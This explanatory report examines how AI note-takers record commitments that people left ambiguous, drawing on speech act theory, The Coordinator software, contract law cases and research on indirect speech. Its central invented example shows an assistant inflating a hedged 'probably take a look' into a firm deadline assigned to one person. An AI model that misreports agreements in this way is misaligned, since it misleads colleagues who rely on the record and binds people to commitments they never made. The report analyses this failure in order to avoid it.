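# How AI assistants should report agreements that people left ambiguous

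## How a conversation becomes a recorded commitment

AI assistants write meeting summaries, task lists drawn from email, notes on support calls, and notes for their own later use. People largely want these texts to record commitments. When one person makes a commitment to another, they owe that person an action, and the other person may rely on it and complain if it never happens. People often agree to things in vague words, but a one-line task entry has little room for vagueness. The assistant can pick the most likely meaning, keep the vague words, or mark the point as unresolved and ask. The aim in each case is calibrated reporting, in which the stated strength of an agreement matches how likely it is that the people made it.

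This report will refer to the following invented exchange as the Ben example. In a planning meeting, Ana says, "We need the migration plan before the client call." Ben answers, "Yeah, I can probably take a look." Chloe adds, "Friday would be good," and Ana says, "Great." The assistant writes in its notes, "Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday."

The note omits "probably", which is certainty inflation, the rewriting of a tentative statement as a more certain one. It also changes "take a look" to "deliver", so Ben, who may have offered only to read a draft, now owes a finished document. Chloe's wish has become Ben's deadline, although Ben said nothing after she spoke. Someone skimming the note an hour later could easily miss these changes, because Ben, the plan and Friday all did come up in the meeting.

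### What Ben did with his words

J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) drew attention to speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, requesting, proposing or accepting. Philosophers of language call what a speaker does with an utterance its force, and they distinguish force from content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". A listener may understand every word and still wonder whether the sentence is a prediction, a command or a threat.

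In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) uses five sentences to show that a speaker can ask whether John will leave the room, predict that he will, order him to, wish that he would, or say that they will leave if he does. The content of the assistant's note, that Ben will produce the migration plan by Friday, could likewise be something Ben promises, Ana requests, Chloe hopes for or a bystander guesses. The note is worded as a prediction, but people will read it as a promise when it appears on a task list.

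Promises are among the acts Austin called commissives, which commit the speaker to a future course of action. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, kept that definition and added that the commitment comes "in varying degrees", much as "I suggest" and "I insist" make the same point at different strengths. He wrote a commissive as C ↑ I (S does A), where C is the point of committing oneself, the arrow means that the world is supposed to change to match the words, and the speaker S expresses an intention (I) to do the act A. He wrote a request or suggestion as ! ↑ W (H does A), where the speaker expresses a want (W) that the hearer H do something. Chloe's remark about Friday was at most a request or suggestion, but the note recorded it as a commitment, replacing Chloe's want with an intention of Ben's.

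A record can describe what happened or direct what someone should do. Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down whatever he takes. Both end up with the same list. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can correct the list, but the shopper can't fix a wrong purchase that way. People use the line about Ben in both ways. On the day of the meeting, they treat it as a description, like the detective's list, and edit it if it is wrong. By Friday, they treat it as an instruction, like the shopping list, and if there is no plan, Ben appears to be at fault.

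Some statements make themselves true. Searle observes that when an umpire calls a runner out and the call survives appeal, the runner is out for baseball purposes regardless of the facts. The umpire can do this because the rules of the game give him that position. A note-taking assistant ordinarily has no such position, so its line about Ben is a report and can be false.

Searle's 1965 paper lists the conditions that must hold for Ben to have promised. Apart from those that apply to any serious talk, the speaker must be talking about a future act of his own. The hearer must want him to do it, and the speaker must believe this. It must not be obvious to both that he would do it anyway. He must intend to do it, or at least take responsibility for intending to, so insincere promises still count as promises. He must also intend his words to put him under an obligation, which Searle calls the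 essential condition. If a speaker can show that he had no such intention, he has shown that he did not promise.

Ben meets most of these conditions. He spoke of something he himself would do, Ana seems to want it, and nobody took it for granted. The difficulty is that the transcript doesn't show whether he took on an obligation. Searle limited his list to explicit promises and set aside those made through hints and elliptical phrases, which are common in meetings, so the list was not designed for cases like this one.

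In *Making Sense of Self Talk*, Geurts (2017) treats the obligation between the two people as what matters in a commitment. If Mel promises to bring Don his newspaper, Don is entitled to plan on having it. Geurts also holds that people can commit themselves without meaning to, as when someone at an auction makes a bid by waving away a fly. Theories of commitment disagree on this and several other points.

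The hearer also has to do something that amounts to accepting, though a nod or an "okay" is enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Fred tells Wilma he will mow the lawn and she replies that he must be joking. Fred then has no commitment that she can hold him to. Even "I hear you" would not be enough. Ana's "Great" sounds like acceptance, but it comes after Chloe's remark, so Ana may have been taking up Ben's offer, approving of Friday, or just closing the topic.

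Designers of office software have worked with a simpler model. *Accomplishment*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes a loop of four acts: one person requests, another promises, the second delivers, and the first accepts the result. The Coordinator, an email system from the 1980s, tracked such loops. An open item on a task list is a loop that has reached the promise stage. Whoever writes Ben's line must therefore assume that "We need the migration plan" was a request to Ben in particular and that his reply was a promise to meet it.

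The idea of implicature helps explain why Ben's reply is so hard to interpret. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it outright. In the stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she says, "I have to work." This conveys that she isn't going, though she could have cancelled the suggestion by adding that she might be able to leave early. Ben said only that he *can* take a look, but saying so straight after Ana's statement of need conveys that he will do something about the plan. But people who choose a weaker statement often convey that the stronger one is not true, as "some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do. By that reasoning, "take a look" conveys that Ben is not offering to write the plan. A competent listener could normally draw either inference, but the first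 supports reading the reply as a commitment to produce the plan and the second counts against it.

The other term is grounding, which means the steps people take to establish that they have understood each other well enough. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe two phases. One person says something, and then the other gives evidence of understanding it, such as an "uh huh" or a fitting next remark. People stop when they believe the understanding is "sufficient for current purposes". In the meeting, it may have been sufficient for Ana to learn that Ben was willing to get involved. But a task list has a different purpose and needs a name, a product and a date, which nobody in the meeting had settled.

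### Five things that can be unclear

The most basic question is whether anyone made a commitment at all. *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think* (Lampert, Dale and Paris, 2008) describes how three annotators looked for requests and commitments in the Enron corpus, a large collection of workplace email. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On a first set of 310 sentences, with guidelines much like those of earlier researchers, kappa was 0.54 for commitments and 0.78 for requests. On 750 sentences, with more explicit guidance on indirect and conditional cases, kappa for commitments rose to 0.74. Some of the early disagreement therefore probably came from the lack of a rule, although a rule can also produce agreement simply by telling annotators which label to use. Even with guidance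 and the whole message in front of them, the annotators could not always agree whether "Let me know if you have any questions" was a real offer of help or just politeness.

A commitment can also be unclear about what is due and when. Ben may owe a glance, a set of comments or a finished plan, and he may owe it by Friday or merely before the client call. Lampert and colleagues treat "Please see attached" in an email as a request, but the words alone don't show whether the recipient should read the document, archive it, or act on it in some other way.

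Who owes the action can be just as uncertain. Ana said "we", so if Ben had not spoken, the need would have fallen to the whole group, with no particular person responsible for it. People also make commitments on behalf of others. On Searle's account, a speaker cannot promise that someone else will act, but can promise to make sure that they do. Lampert and colleagues still count such statements as commitments, because they are common in the Enron messages and at least some of them seemed important to capture. An assistant that hears Ana say "Ben will handle it" has to work out whether Ben ever agreed.

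A commitment may also depend on a condition. Someone who says "I'll do it if the test server is back up" hasn't agreed to do anything while the server is down, so a note that omits the "if" records a different commitment. Lampert and colleagues found conditional cases very common in email, and their annotators needed guidance on them to reach even moderate agreement. Ben stated no condition, but his "probably" may imply one, such as finishing his other work in time, or it may only be politeness.

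The last question is whether the group decided anything or only discussed it. The column in Communications of the ACM distinguishes conversations for action from conversations for possibilities, in which people explore what they might do. The second kind often ends when someone declares that the group will take one of the options, which managers usually call a decision. Whether Ana's "Great" was such a declaration depends partly on her role. It might settle the Friday date if she heads the project, but it might only be encouragement if she is a colleague of the same rank.

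Unlike mishearing, all of these doubts can remain when everyone has heard every word correctly. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) imagine Ann telling Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might hear "She's sleeping". Or he might hear the right words and think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. A recording would correct the first mistake but not the others. It would also expose an invented commitment. If the note had added that Ben would brief the client, the recording would contain no remark to support it. But careful listeners who played back the Ben example would hear the same four remarks and might still disagree about what he had committed to do.

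### Where the records are written

Recorded commitments are most familiar from meeting notes, where they usually appear under a heading like "action items". In support-call notes, an employee's "we should be able to refund that" can turn into "refund promised", and the next employee to open the file will see only the note. Assistants also pull tasks out of email and chat threads into separate lists. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, store notes in one session and load them in another. An agent reading its own notes may no longer have the original conversation to check them against.

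A wrong reading can do more harm when the record is separated from the original words. Lampert and colleagues distinguish between highlighting a commitment inside an email, where the reader can see the whole message, and copying it to a task list, where it loses its context. They were building for the first use and chose to mark doubtful cases because they thought a missed task was more troublesome than a false alarm. That choice is sensible when the reader can look at the highlighted sentence and dismiss it, but it works badly for a list that shows only the assistant's wording.

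### Three ways to write the Ben item

To *resolve* is to record the likeliest reading as though it were settled:

> Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday.

To *preserve* is to report the words at their original strength and give no verdict on what they amount to:

> Ana said the team needs the migration plan before the client call. Ben said he can probably take a look. Chloe said Friday would be good, and Ana said "Great."

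To *flag* is to mark the item as unsettled and, where possible, ask the people concerned:

> The owner and deadline for the migration plan aren't settled. Ben said he could probably take a look, and Chloe suggested Friday. Ben, are you writing the plan, and does Friday work for you?

An assistant can resolve an ambiguity without exaggerating. If it judged that Ben most likely meant a review, it would write "Ben will review the migration plan", which still counts as resolving because the reader gets no hint of doubt. Preserving and flagging are easy to confuse because both keep Ben's "probably", but flagging also claims that the matter is unsettled. That claim can be wrong, for example if Ben always talks this way and everyone in the room knew he had just taken the job.

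If so, the flagged note contains a missed commitment, one that the record omits or understates. If Ben meant only to glance at a draft, the resolved note contains a false commitment, one that he did not make or made in a weaker form. Asking him would settle which note is wrong, but it would interrupt him. Asking is easy while Ana, Ben and Chloe are still on the call. It is harder in a support centre after the customer has hung up, where the assistant may be able to mark the doubt but have no one to ask.

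## The case for resolving: people need to know who owes what

People open a task list to find out what they have to do and what they can expect from others. If the assistant records only that Ben can probably take a look, Ana can't tell whether to plan the client call around a finished document, and Ben can't tell whether anyone is waiting for one. Supporters of resolving want the assistant to record one commitment, with an owner and a date, whenever it can reasonably infer what people meant.

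Someone has to interpret Ben's words before the work can go ahead, and the assistant is often better placed to do so than the reader. It has the whole conversation, while a colleague who missed the meeting has only the entry. If the assistant copies the vague words, readers may each interpret them differently.

A definite entry is also easier to correct. Ben may read that he can probably take a look, agree that he said so, and move on without realising that Ana expects a document. If he reads that he will deliver the plan by Friday, he has something to object to. This only helps if Ben reads the entry before anyone relies on it.

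### The conversation for action

The most developed version of this view comes from the design of office software. Fernando Flores, a former cabinet minister in Chile, wrote a doctoral thesis at Berkeley in 1980 on communication in organisations. According to Communications of the ACM's *The Other Side of Language*, he saw an organisation as a network of commitments that people make in conversation. With the computer scientist Terry Winograd he worked out what they called the conversation for action, a detailed form of the loop of request, promise, delivery and acceptance. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, describes the moves that each person can make at each point. With Ana asking and Ben answering, it runs as follows:

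1. Ana makes a request. It comes with conditions of satisfaction, meaning whatever has to be true for the request to count as met.
2. Ben promises, declines or makes a counter-offer. If he declines, the conversation is over. If he offers something else, such as comments on a draft, Ana can accept that, cancel her request or make a counter-offer of her own.
3. After promising, Ben does the work and reports that he has finished. The work itself is not part of the conversation, but the report is.
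4. Ana declares that she is satisfied, which ends the conversation. If she thinks the conditions haven't been met, she rejects the report and Ben is again bound by his promise.

Either of them can propose new conditions or back out along the way. Winograd calls a conversation complete when both people recognise that neither is waiting for the other to act. Ben can complete it by cancelling his promise. Ana then doesn't get her plan, but she knows this and can ask someone else. If Ben had only said "probably", she wouldn't know whether she needed to.

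The column in Communications of the ACM describes what can happen when people leave such things unsettled. In the mid-1980s its writer ran a research institute whose three dozen scientists thought their job was to make discoveries in no particular time frame, while their sponsors thought the scientists owed them specific results by specific dates. He sent the sponsors more brochures, reports and papers, with little effect. Most of the trouble disappeared once he brought the two sides together to make requests and promises to each other. This is one manager's recollection, but it shows how people can work together for a long time without noticing that they disagree about what one side owes the other. It doesn't show that a third party could have fixed the problem by writing down the likelier reading, since a note-taker who adopted the sponsors' view would have given the scientists deadlines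 they had never accepted.

The theory also leaves room for vague promises. Winograd points out that people can commit themselves by saying "I guess" or with just a facial gesture, so Ben's "probably" does not rule out a promise. Whether it was one depends on the background that speaker and listener share. Winograd accepts that they may interpret it differently, and that each person understands the conditions of satisfaction in their own way.

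### Software that made people choose

Flores founded a company to sell The Coordinator, an email program built on this theory. By 1990, according to Communications of the ACM, nearly half a million copies were in use. To start a conversation for action, a user had to choose "Request" or "Offer" from a menu. For a request, the program then asked for a recipient, a short description of the action, the text of the message, and dates for a reply, for completion and for a reminder. The dates were optional, but Winograd reports that experienced users almost always filled in at least one, and that dates played "a surprisingly large role in producing effective conversations".

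The person who received a request chose a reply from another menu. The main options were to promise, make a counter-offer, decline, or report that the work was already done. Choosing "Promise" produced a message that began "I promise to do as you request", which the user could edit or send as it was. Other replies did not move the conversation forward, such as "Acknowledge", which only confirmed that the request had arrived, and "Commit-to-commit", which Winograd translates as "I'll let you know by Thursday if I can do it."

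Ben's answer in the meeting could fit at least four of these options. He may have been promising the plan, counter-offering a review, agreeing to say later whether he could do it, or only acknowledging that Ana needed something. In The Coordinator he would have had to pick one, and Ana would have seen which. He could still have promised carelessly or insincerely, but she would have known what he was claiming to do.

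These labels let users list the promises they had made, or the conversations in which someone was waiting for them to reply. Winograd stresses that these are different. If Ana makes Ben an offer, it is Ben's turn to reply, but he has promised nothing. A modern task list that puts both kinds of item under "Ben" loses the distinction.

The Coordinator did not interpret the text of messages. Winograd called this a key design issue and wrote, "Let people do the interpretation of natural language". A request might be just "Noon?" if the two people often had lunch together, and the program didn't need to interpret it because the sender had already labelled it as a request. An AI assistant that turns a meeting into a task list does the interpretation that Winograd left to people. His design supports keeping definite records of commitments, but it gives much less support for letting software decide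 which commitments people made.

### Why vagueness costs more at a distance

In a small office, Ana can walk over to Ben's desk and ask what he meant. Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, argued that organisations need some uniformity wherever people cannot routinely clear up vagueness through personal contact and knowledge of one another. An organisation with 10,000 employees around the world and thousands of suppliers is usually in that position. Winograd was defending The Coordinator against Lucy Suchman, who objected to any universal system of categories for organisational behaviour and restated her objection in *Speech Acts and Voices* (Suchman, 1995).

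Winograd compared this with bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business early in the twentieth century by keeping customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers from it. This worked, even with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed to know how much had come in and gone out and for what, and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of it. Bookkeeping also lets two businesses match their accounts, which they could not do if every clerk used a private system. Winograd thought that explicit records of requests and promises similarly make cooperation possible among people who don't know each other.

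The comparison suits commitments in one respect. A supplier in another country who reads "Ben can probably take a look" doesn't know whether Ben is a cautious person who always delivers or an agreeable one who rarely does. Ana knows which, so she loses little if the note keeps his wording. But a bookkeeper usually records a payment that somebody made, whereas a note-taker may have to decide whether anyone made a promise at all. A standard format makes entries comparable but not correct, and a list looks just as orderly when an assistant has guessed half the owners and dates.

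Winograd also reported that systems of this kind had much more success in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than in organising the dealings of researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people tend to welcome explicit structure where their work already runs on forms and procedures, and to see it as an imposition where it does not. He gave no measurements, and he helped to develop the theory he was defending, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that resolving will work better for a refund request in a support centre, where both sides know roughly what counts as a yes, than for a loose discussion of what a team might do next quarter. Winograd also agreed with Suchman that such descriptions of work succeed only if the people described help to produce them, which they do not when an assistant writes up a meeting on its own and files the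 result.

### How courts decide whether someone agreed

Courts have long had to resolve ambiguous agreements. When a buyer insists that there was a deal and the seller denies it, the court has to find for one of them. Courts in common-law countries generally use an objective test, based on what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from a party's words and conduct. What the party privately intended usually doesn't matter.

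In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a case from the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, the parties disagreed about whether they had made a serious agreement at all. One Saturday night in December 1952, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell their farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000, and both Zehmers signed it. Zehmer and Lucy had been drinking. Zehmer later testified that he was bluffing to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke. Lucy testified that they had discussed the sale for thirty or forty minutes, and that Zehmer had changed "I" to "We" in a second draft so that Mrs Zehmer would sign too. The next day Lucy arranged for his brother to take a half share, and soon afterwards hired a lawyer to check the title.

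The trial court dismissed Lucy's claim, but the appeal court reversed and ordered the Zehmers to sell. It thought the evidence showed a serious transaction. It added that the sale would be binding even if Zehmer had been joking, because the law attributes to a person "an intention corresponding to the reasonable meaning of his words and ...". A hidden intention would matter only if the other party knew about it.

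The rule protects people who act on what they reasonably understood, as Lucy did when he brought in his brother and a lawyer. It would protect Ana too. If any sensible colleague would have taken Ben to be promising a finished plan, Ana can arrange the client call around it, and a doubt Ben kept to himself is no reason to leave the task off the list.

A more recent case began in March 2021, when Kent Mickleborough, a grain buyer for South West Terminal in Saskatchewan, spoke by phone to Chris Achter, who ran a farming company. Mickleborough then drew up a contract for 87 tonnes of flax at $17 a bushel, with delivery in "Nov". He signed it and texted Achter a photo of the front page with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji. His flax crop failed, and he delivered nothing in November, when the price had reached $41 a bushel. Achter said the emoji only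 meant he had received the message.

In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), a judge of the King's Bench for Saskatchewan asked what a reasonable bystander who knew the background would have understood the thumbs-up to mean. The most important background was the two men's earlier dealings. On three occasions in 2020, Mickleborough had sent Achter a photograph of a wheat contract and asked him to confirm the terms. Achter had answered "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and had delivered the grain each time. The judge concluded that the thumbs-up served the same purpose as those replies. He awarded the buyer $82,200.21, the difference between the November price and the contract price on 87 tonnes.

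Achter's company appealed, arguing among other things that a thumbs-up is inherently ambiguous. In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan accepted that the symbol can mean several things, including that someone has merely received a message, but held that it can still have a particular meaning in particular circumstances. The court dismissed the appeal two to one. All three judges agreed that the parties had made a contract, but the dissenting judge would have allowed the appeal because the emoji did not, in that judge's view, count as a signature, which a provincial statute required before a court could enforce the sale. In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada refused the company permission to appeal, so the award stands.

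The courts also settled a vague date. Achter's company argued that "Nov" was too uncertain because it gave no year. The trial judge found that, given the two men's conversation and earlier dealings, "Nov" could only sensibly mean November 2021, and the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan agreed. The appeal court also observed that refusing to recognise such deals would let people walk away from bargains they had made. A supporter of resolving could similarly argue that a note preserving every "probably" gives Ben a way out of a task that everyone in the room, including Ben, knew he had taken.

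Still, the dissenting judge had a point when he wrote that one purpose of requiring a signature is to make people aware that they are binding themselves. Choosing "Promise" from a menu in The Coordinator had some of the same effect. Ben did nothing comparable in the meeting, so an assistant that records his remark as a promise gives it a formality he had no chance to consider.

### When the law finds no agreement

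Under the objective test, very few words are often enough to form a contract, but there must be some sign of assent. Article 18(1) of the Vienna convention on international sales of goods provides that a statement or other conduct indicating assent is an acceptance, but that "silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." In its digest of cases under the convention, UNCITRAL (2004), the United Nations body for international trade law, reports that silence can still count as acceptance when an established practice between the two sides, or a usage that binds them, gives it that effect. In one American case, the court found that earlier dealings had created a duty to object promptly, and it treated a late objection as acceptance.

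Ben said nothing after Chloe suggested Friday. Under a rule like Article 18(1), his silence alone would not make Friday his deadline. His silence might count as agreement if this team always treated an unopposed date as fixed, just as the thumbs-up took its meaning from three earlier wheat contracts.

Courts also refuse to pick a reading when the evidence doesn't favour one. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, a merchant sued two buyers who had refused 125 bales of cotton. The contract described the cotton as arriving from Bombay on the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name had left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, and the merchant offered cotton from the December one. The Court of Exchequer stopped the buyers' lawyer during his argument and ruled for his clients without giving reasons. The familiar explanation, that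 the parties had no meeting of minds and so no binding contract, comes from that lawyer's argument.

The result fits with the Virginia farm sale, where the court applied its rule to words with "but one reasonable meaning". Nothing in the cotton contract showed which *Peerless* was meant. An agreement can also fail because it is too vague. In the flax case, the dissenting judge at the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan stated the general rule that a contract is unenforceable if the parties left an essential term open or expressed themselves so unclearly that a court cannot tell what they meant.

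In the Ben example, these rules support a more modest entry than the one the assistant wrote. A reasonable colleague would probably conclude that Ben had agreed to do something about the plan. Without knowing how he usually talks, that colleague would have little basis for deciding whether he had agreed to write it or review it, and even less for holding him to Friday. An assistant that followed the law's approach would sometimes record a firm commitment based on a single "Yup", and would leave some tasks without an owner because nobody had said enough to take them on.

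### What a court has that a note-taker lacks

People tolerate all-or-nothing court decisions about ambiguous words partly because of the procedure behind them. In the flax case, both sides gave sworn written evidence, and lawyers cross-examined all three witnesses. Achter said he had expected a different kind of contract, one that would excuse him if the crop failed, and acknowledged that he had never mentioned this to Mickleborough. The judge could not have learned either fact from the text messages alone.

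An assistant usually has only the transcript. It may have heard both Ana and Ben, but it hasn't asked either what they understood, and it may have no record of earlier meetings. The earlier wheat contracts were central to the flax judgment, and a reader with only the thumbs-up would have had much weaker grounds for calling it a promise. An assistant with access to a team's past messages and completed tasks would be in a better position. If Ben had said "I can probably take a look" three times before and produced a finished document each time, the entry in the notes would be a fair reading of his words.

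Courts also have a rule for cases where the evidence falls short. In an ordinary civil case, the person claiming an agreement has to show that one more likely than not existed. Lucy lost at his first hearing because the trial court thought he had not established his right to the farm. A summariser could similarly record a commitment only when the transcript makes one more likely than not. That would still be resolving, and it would prevent some false commitments. But an assistant that was 55 per cent sure Ben took the job would write the same line as if it were 99 per cent sure, so readers could not tell how sure it was. A judge who decides a close case normally explains why. Anyone can read what Achter said in his defence in the appeal judgment about the thumbs-up, which runs to more than sixty pages including the dissent, whereas the entry about Ben is a single sentence that gives no reasons.

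The losing side in court can appeal, which matters because judges make mistakes and disagree. The Virginia appeal court reversed the trial court, and the Saskatchewan judges split on the signature. But more than four years passed between Achter's emoji and the final ruling, which is far too slow for a task list. A note-taker can send the entry to Ben straight after the meeting and let him correct it. If he does so within the hour, a wrong guess does very little harm, and this may be the best practical argument for resolving.

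The difficulty comes when Ben doesn't reply. Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, notes that someone who makes an offer cannot bind the other side by stating in it that silence will count as acceptance. An assistant that ends its summary with "these actions stand unless you object" attempts much the same thing. A team can agree to work that way, however. On a Norwegian hospital ward that Winograd uses as an example, staff treat a request as accepted unless someone explicitly rejects it, and they are trained to read the forms. Colleagues who have adopted such a rule can reasonably treat Ben's silence as a yes, but a customer who rang a support line once and never saw the notes has not agreed to one.

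## The case for preserving: ambiguity can be deliberate

Ben may have said "probably" on purpose. He might have wanted to see how much work the migration plan involved before promising it, or to avoid turning Ana down in front of Chloe. If so, an assistant that writes "Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday" overrides his choice. Supporters of preserving would keep his wording and let the people involved decide what it means. Preserving also means keeping clear commitments clear, so if Ben says "I'll send the plan on Friday", the note should report that he said he will.

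### Who chooses the categories

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the political argument for this view in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993). She argued that software built on speech act theory brings with it "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". Her main example was The Coordinator, whose users had to label their messages as requests, promises and so on.

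Her argument draws partly on studies of recorded conversations, which find that speakers adjust what they are doing as they go, depending on how listeners respond. Ben may have had no settled intention when he began speaking, and whether his remark became an offer may have depended on what Ana did next. If he is asked to choose from a menu of speech acts, there may not be a right answer yet.

The rest of Suchman's argument concerns power. Labelled messages leave a record that people can later use to hold each other to account, which Suchman compared to a bookkeeper's ledger of paid and outstanding debts. The Coordinator's designers had reported that it worked best where users were confident of their position and power. Suchman concluded that the system helped keep an existing order in place. She contrasted this with the sociologist Harvey Sacks's example of young drivers who called themselves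 "hotrodders". Adults classed them as teenagers, but by using their own word, they could decide who belonged and how members should behave.

Her objection applies more strongly to an AI note-taker, because it labels remarks itself, using headings that a vendor or a manager chose. Ben may never see the label it gives his remark.

Winograd answered by comparing such records to bookkeeping and to dance notation, which doesn't stop anyone from studying dance in other ways. He thought Suchman had mistaken a practical tool for a complete theory of human behaviour. He agreed that it would be "a dangerous form of blindness" to think any representation captures what matters to people in a situation. But he maintained that requests and commitments are implicit whenever people coordinate their actions.

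Twelve commentaries followed, and Suchman responded to them in 1995. By her account, Michael Lynch separated two claims that the designers had treated as one. The first is that the software makes explicit a structure that people's dealings already have. The second is that it supplies a structure that people can or should answer to. Someone could likewise defend the line about Ben by arguing that he did commit himself, or by arguing that a team works better when every task has an owner. The second argument may be sound, but it doesn't show that Ben promised anything.

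Bill Curtis expected people to judge coordination software by its performance rather than its politics. Suchman replied that someone has to define good performance first, and that people in the same organisation often want different things. This seems right for meeting notes, where a manager may rate a summariser highly because every item has an owner, while the owners rate it poorly because they never agreed to own those items.

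Wanda Orlikowski pointed out that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that finding out which requires examining the particular scheme, setting and users. Suchman accepted this and said she objected to people imposing categories on others, supposedly to improve them. Richard Harper complained that she hadn't studied anyone using The Coordinator, and she acknowledged that her critique rested on its designers' writings. Her critique therefore can't show that the program harmed its users, but it still supports the modest principle she and Winograd agreed on, that people should have a say in records about them.

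### Why people speak indirectly

Speakers can have good reasons for leaving things open. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) starts from the idea that conversation mixes cooperation with conflict. A speaker often can't tell how a listener will take a proposal, and indirect wording lets the speaker plausibly deny having made it.

*Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) explains this with a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. In a simple version of the reasoning, let q be the chance that the officer is corrupt, and let B, T and A be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest.

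- If the driver says nothing, the cost is T.
- If the driver offers a bribe openly, the average cost is qB + (1 − q)A, because an honest officer makes an arrest.
- If the driver only hints, the average cost is qB + (1 − q)T, because a corrupt officer takes the hint and an honest one ignores it and writes the ticket.

Compared with the open offer, the hint lowers the expected loss by (1 − q)(A − T). This difference grows with the chance of a hostile listener and with the harm from a bad reaction. Real officers may miss a hint or make an arrest because of one, which would reduce the advantage.

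Lee and Pinker argue that the same logic applies when the stakes are emotional, as when a diner tries to slip money to a head waiter for a table. It could apply to Ben too. A flat refusal might annoy Ana, and a firm promise might embarrass him later. "I can probably take a look" avoids both risks, and Ana can still press him if she needs more. People hedge opinions in a similar way. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) describes a speaker who is thrilled by an election result but calls it "interesting" so that she can retreat if her listener disagrees. An assistant that reported her as a supporter of the winner would make it impossible for her to retreat.

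However, Lee and Pinker also found evidence that ordinary office talk works differently. In one story from a questionnaire that 114 people completed, a new employee at a finance firm needed help with a statistical analysis. The researchers varied whether the helper was a supervisor or another new employee, whether the two had been college roommates or hardly knew each other, and whether the job would take 10 to 15 minutes or more than three hours. Participants rated how likely the employee was to use each of five wordings, ranging from "Please help me out with this analysis" to a complaint about missing the deadline, with no request. Greater social distance, a more powerful helper and a bigger favour affected how polite participants expected the employee to be, but did not make hints seem more likely.

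Much of the hedging in meetings may therefore be courtesy, so an assistant shouldn't assume that Ben was keeping his options open. If it preserves his words, it doesn't have to assume anything about why he used them.

*The logic of indirect speech* also explains why people use hints that fool nobody. A plain statement creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Ana and Ben may each be fairly sure that he will end up writing the plan, but until someone says so, he can still back out without openly breaking his word. Once the shared notes contain "Ben will deliver the migration plan", Ana and Ben each know that the other has seen it, and that Chloe has too. Resolving the ambiguity can therefore change what people can hold each other to, even when the assistant guesses correctly. This is a better argument for preserving than the risk of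 error, because greater accuracy would not remove the problem.

### What happens when a speaker denies the implied meaning

A speaker can use a hedge as an escape only if other people allow it. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, tested this with four short stories. In one, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he says he went to the laundry room. She assumes he was doing his laundry, but later hears that he spent the afternoon with a student called Sara. In some versions, Tommy denies having said he was doing laundry and explains that he only meant he was helping Sara with the washing machine. The researchers also varied his motive by making Tommy and Thelma a couple in some versions, which gave him a reason to mislead her, and siblings in others.

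In the first experiment, 507 people rated from 1 to 6 how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them. A motive to mislead multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 2.91). The denial made no significant difference, with or without a motive.

In the second, 752 people chose among five answers about what the speaker had meant, from clearly one thing to clearly the other. Here the denial had a strong effect (p < 0.001), moving people who read it towards the speaker's own explanation. People also revised the first interpretation when they learned only that it was false. The speaker's motive had no detectable effect (p = 0.71).

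People seemed ready to believe a speaker who said "that's not what I meant", but they blamed the speaker just as much. Bonalumi and colleagues had expected people who believed the speaker to assign less blame. They suspect that some participants in the second experiment chose an answer they could defend in an argument rather than one they privately believed. The stories were also about past events, not promises. Still, the results suggest that saying "probably" protects Ben less than he might hope. If he produces nothing and says he only offered to look, his colleagues may believe him and still be annoyed.

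Listeners also take account of a speaker's habits. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) analyzed responses from 56 people to two kinds of speaker. In an opening example, one kind denied an implied meaning and the other stood by it. Participants then rated what each speaker meant by remarks such as "the CV is not good", on a seven-point scale from good to bad. They more readily took "not good" to mean "bad" when the speaker was the kind who stood by an implied meaning.

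If the note keeps Ben's words, Ana can use what she knows about him to interpret them. She can't do that if the assistant has already rewritten them as a promise. A supplier who has never met Ben can't do it in either case.

### Vagueness that holds a group together

Groups, like individuals, use vague wording. In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, called this strategic ambiguity. People with different aims can unite behind a statement that each interprets differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of the protest slogan "we are the 99%", which brought together people angry about debt, housing and wages. Diplomats also leave clauses open so that states with conflicting interests can sign. If an AI assistant settles on one meaning, the parties may discover that they never agreed and stop cooperating.

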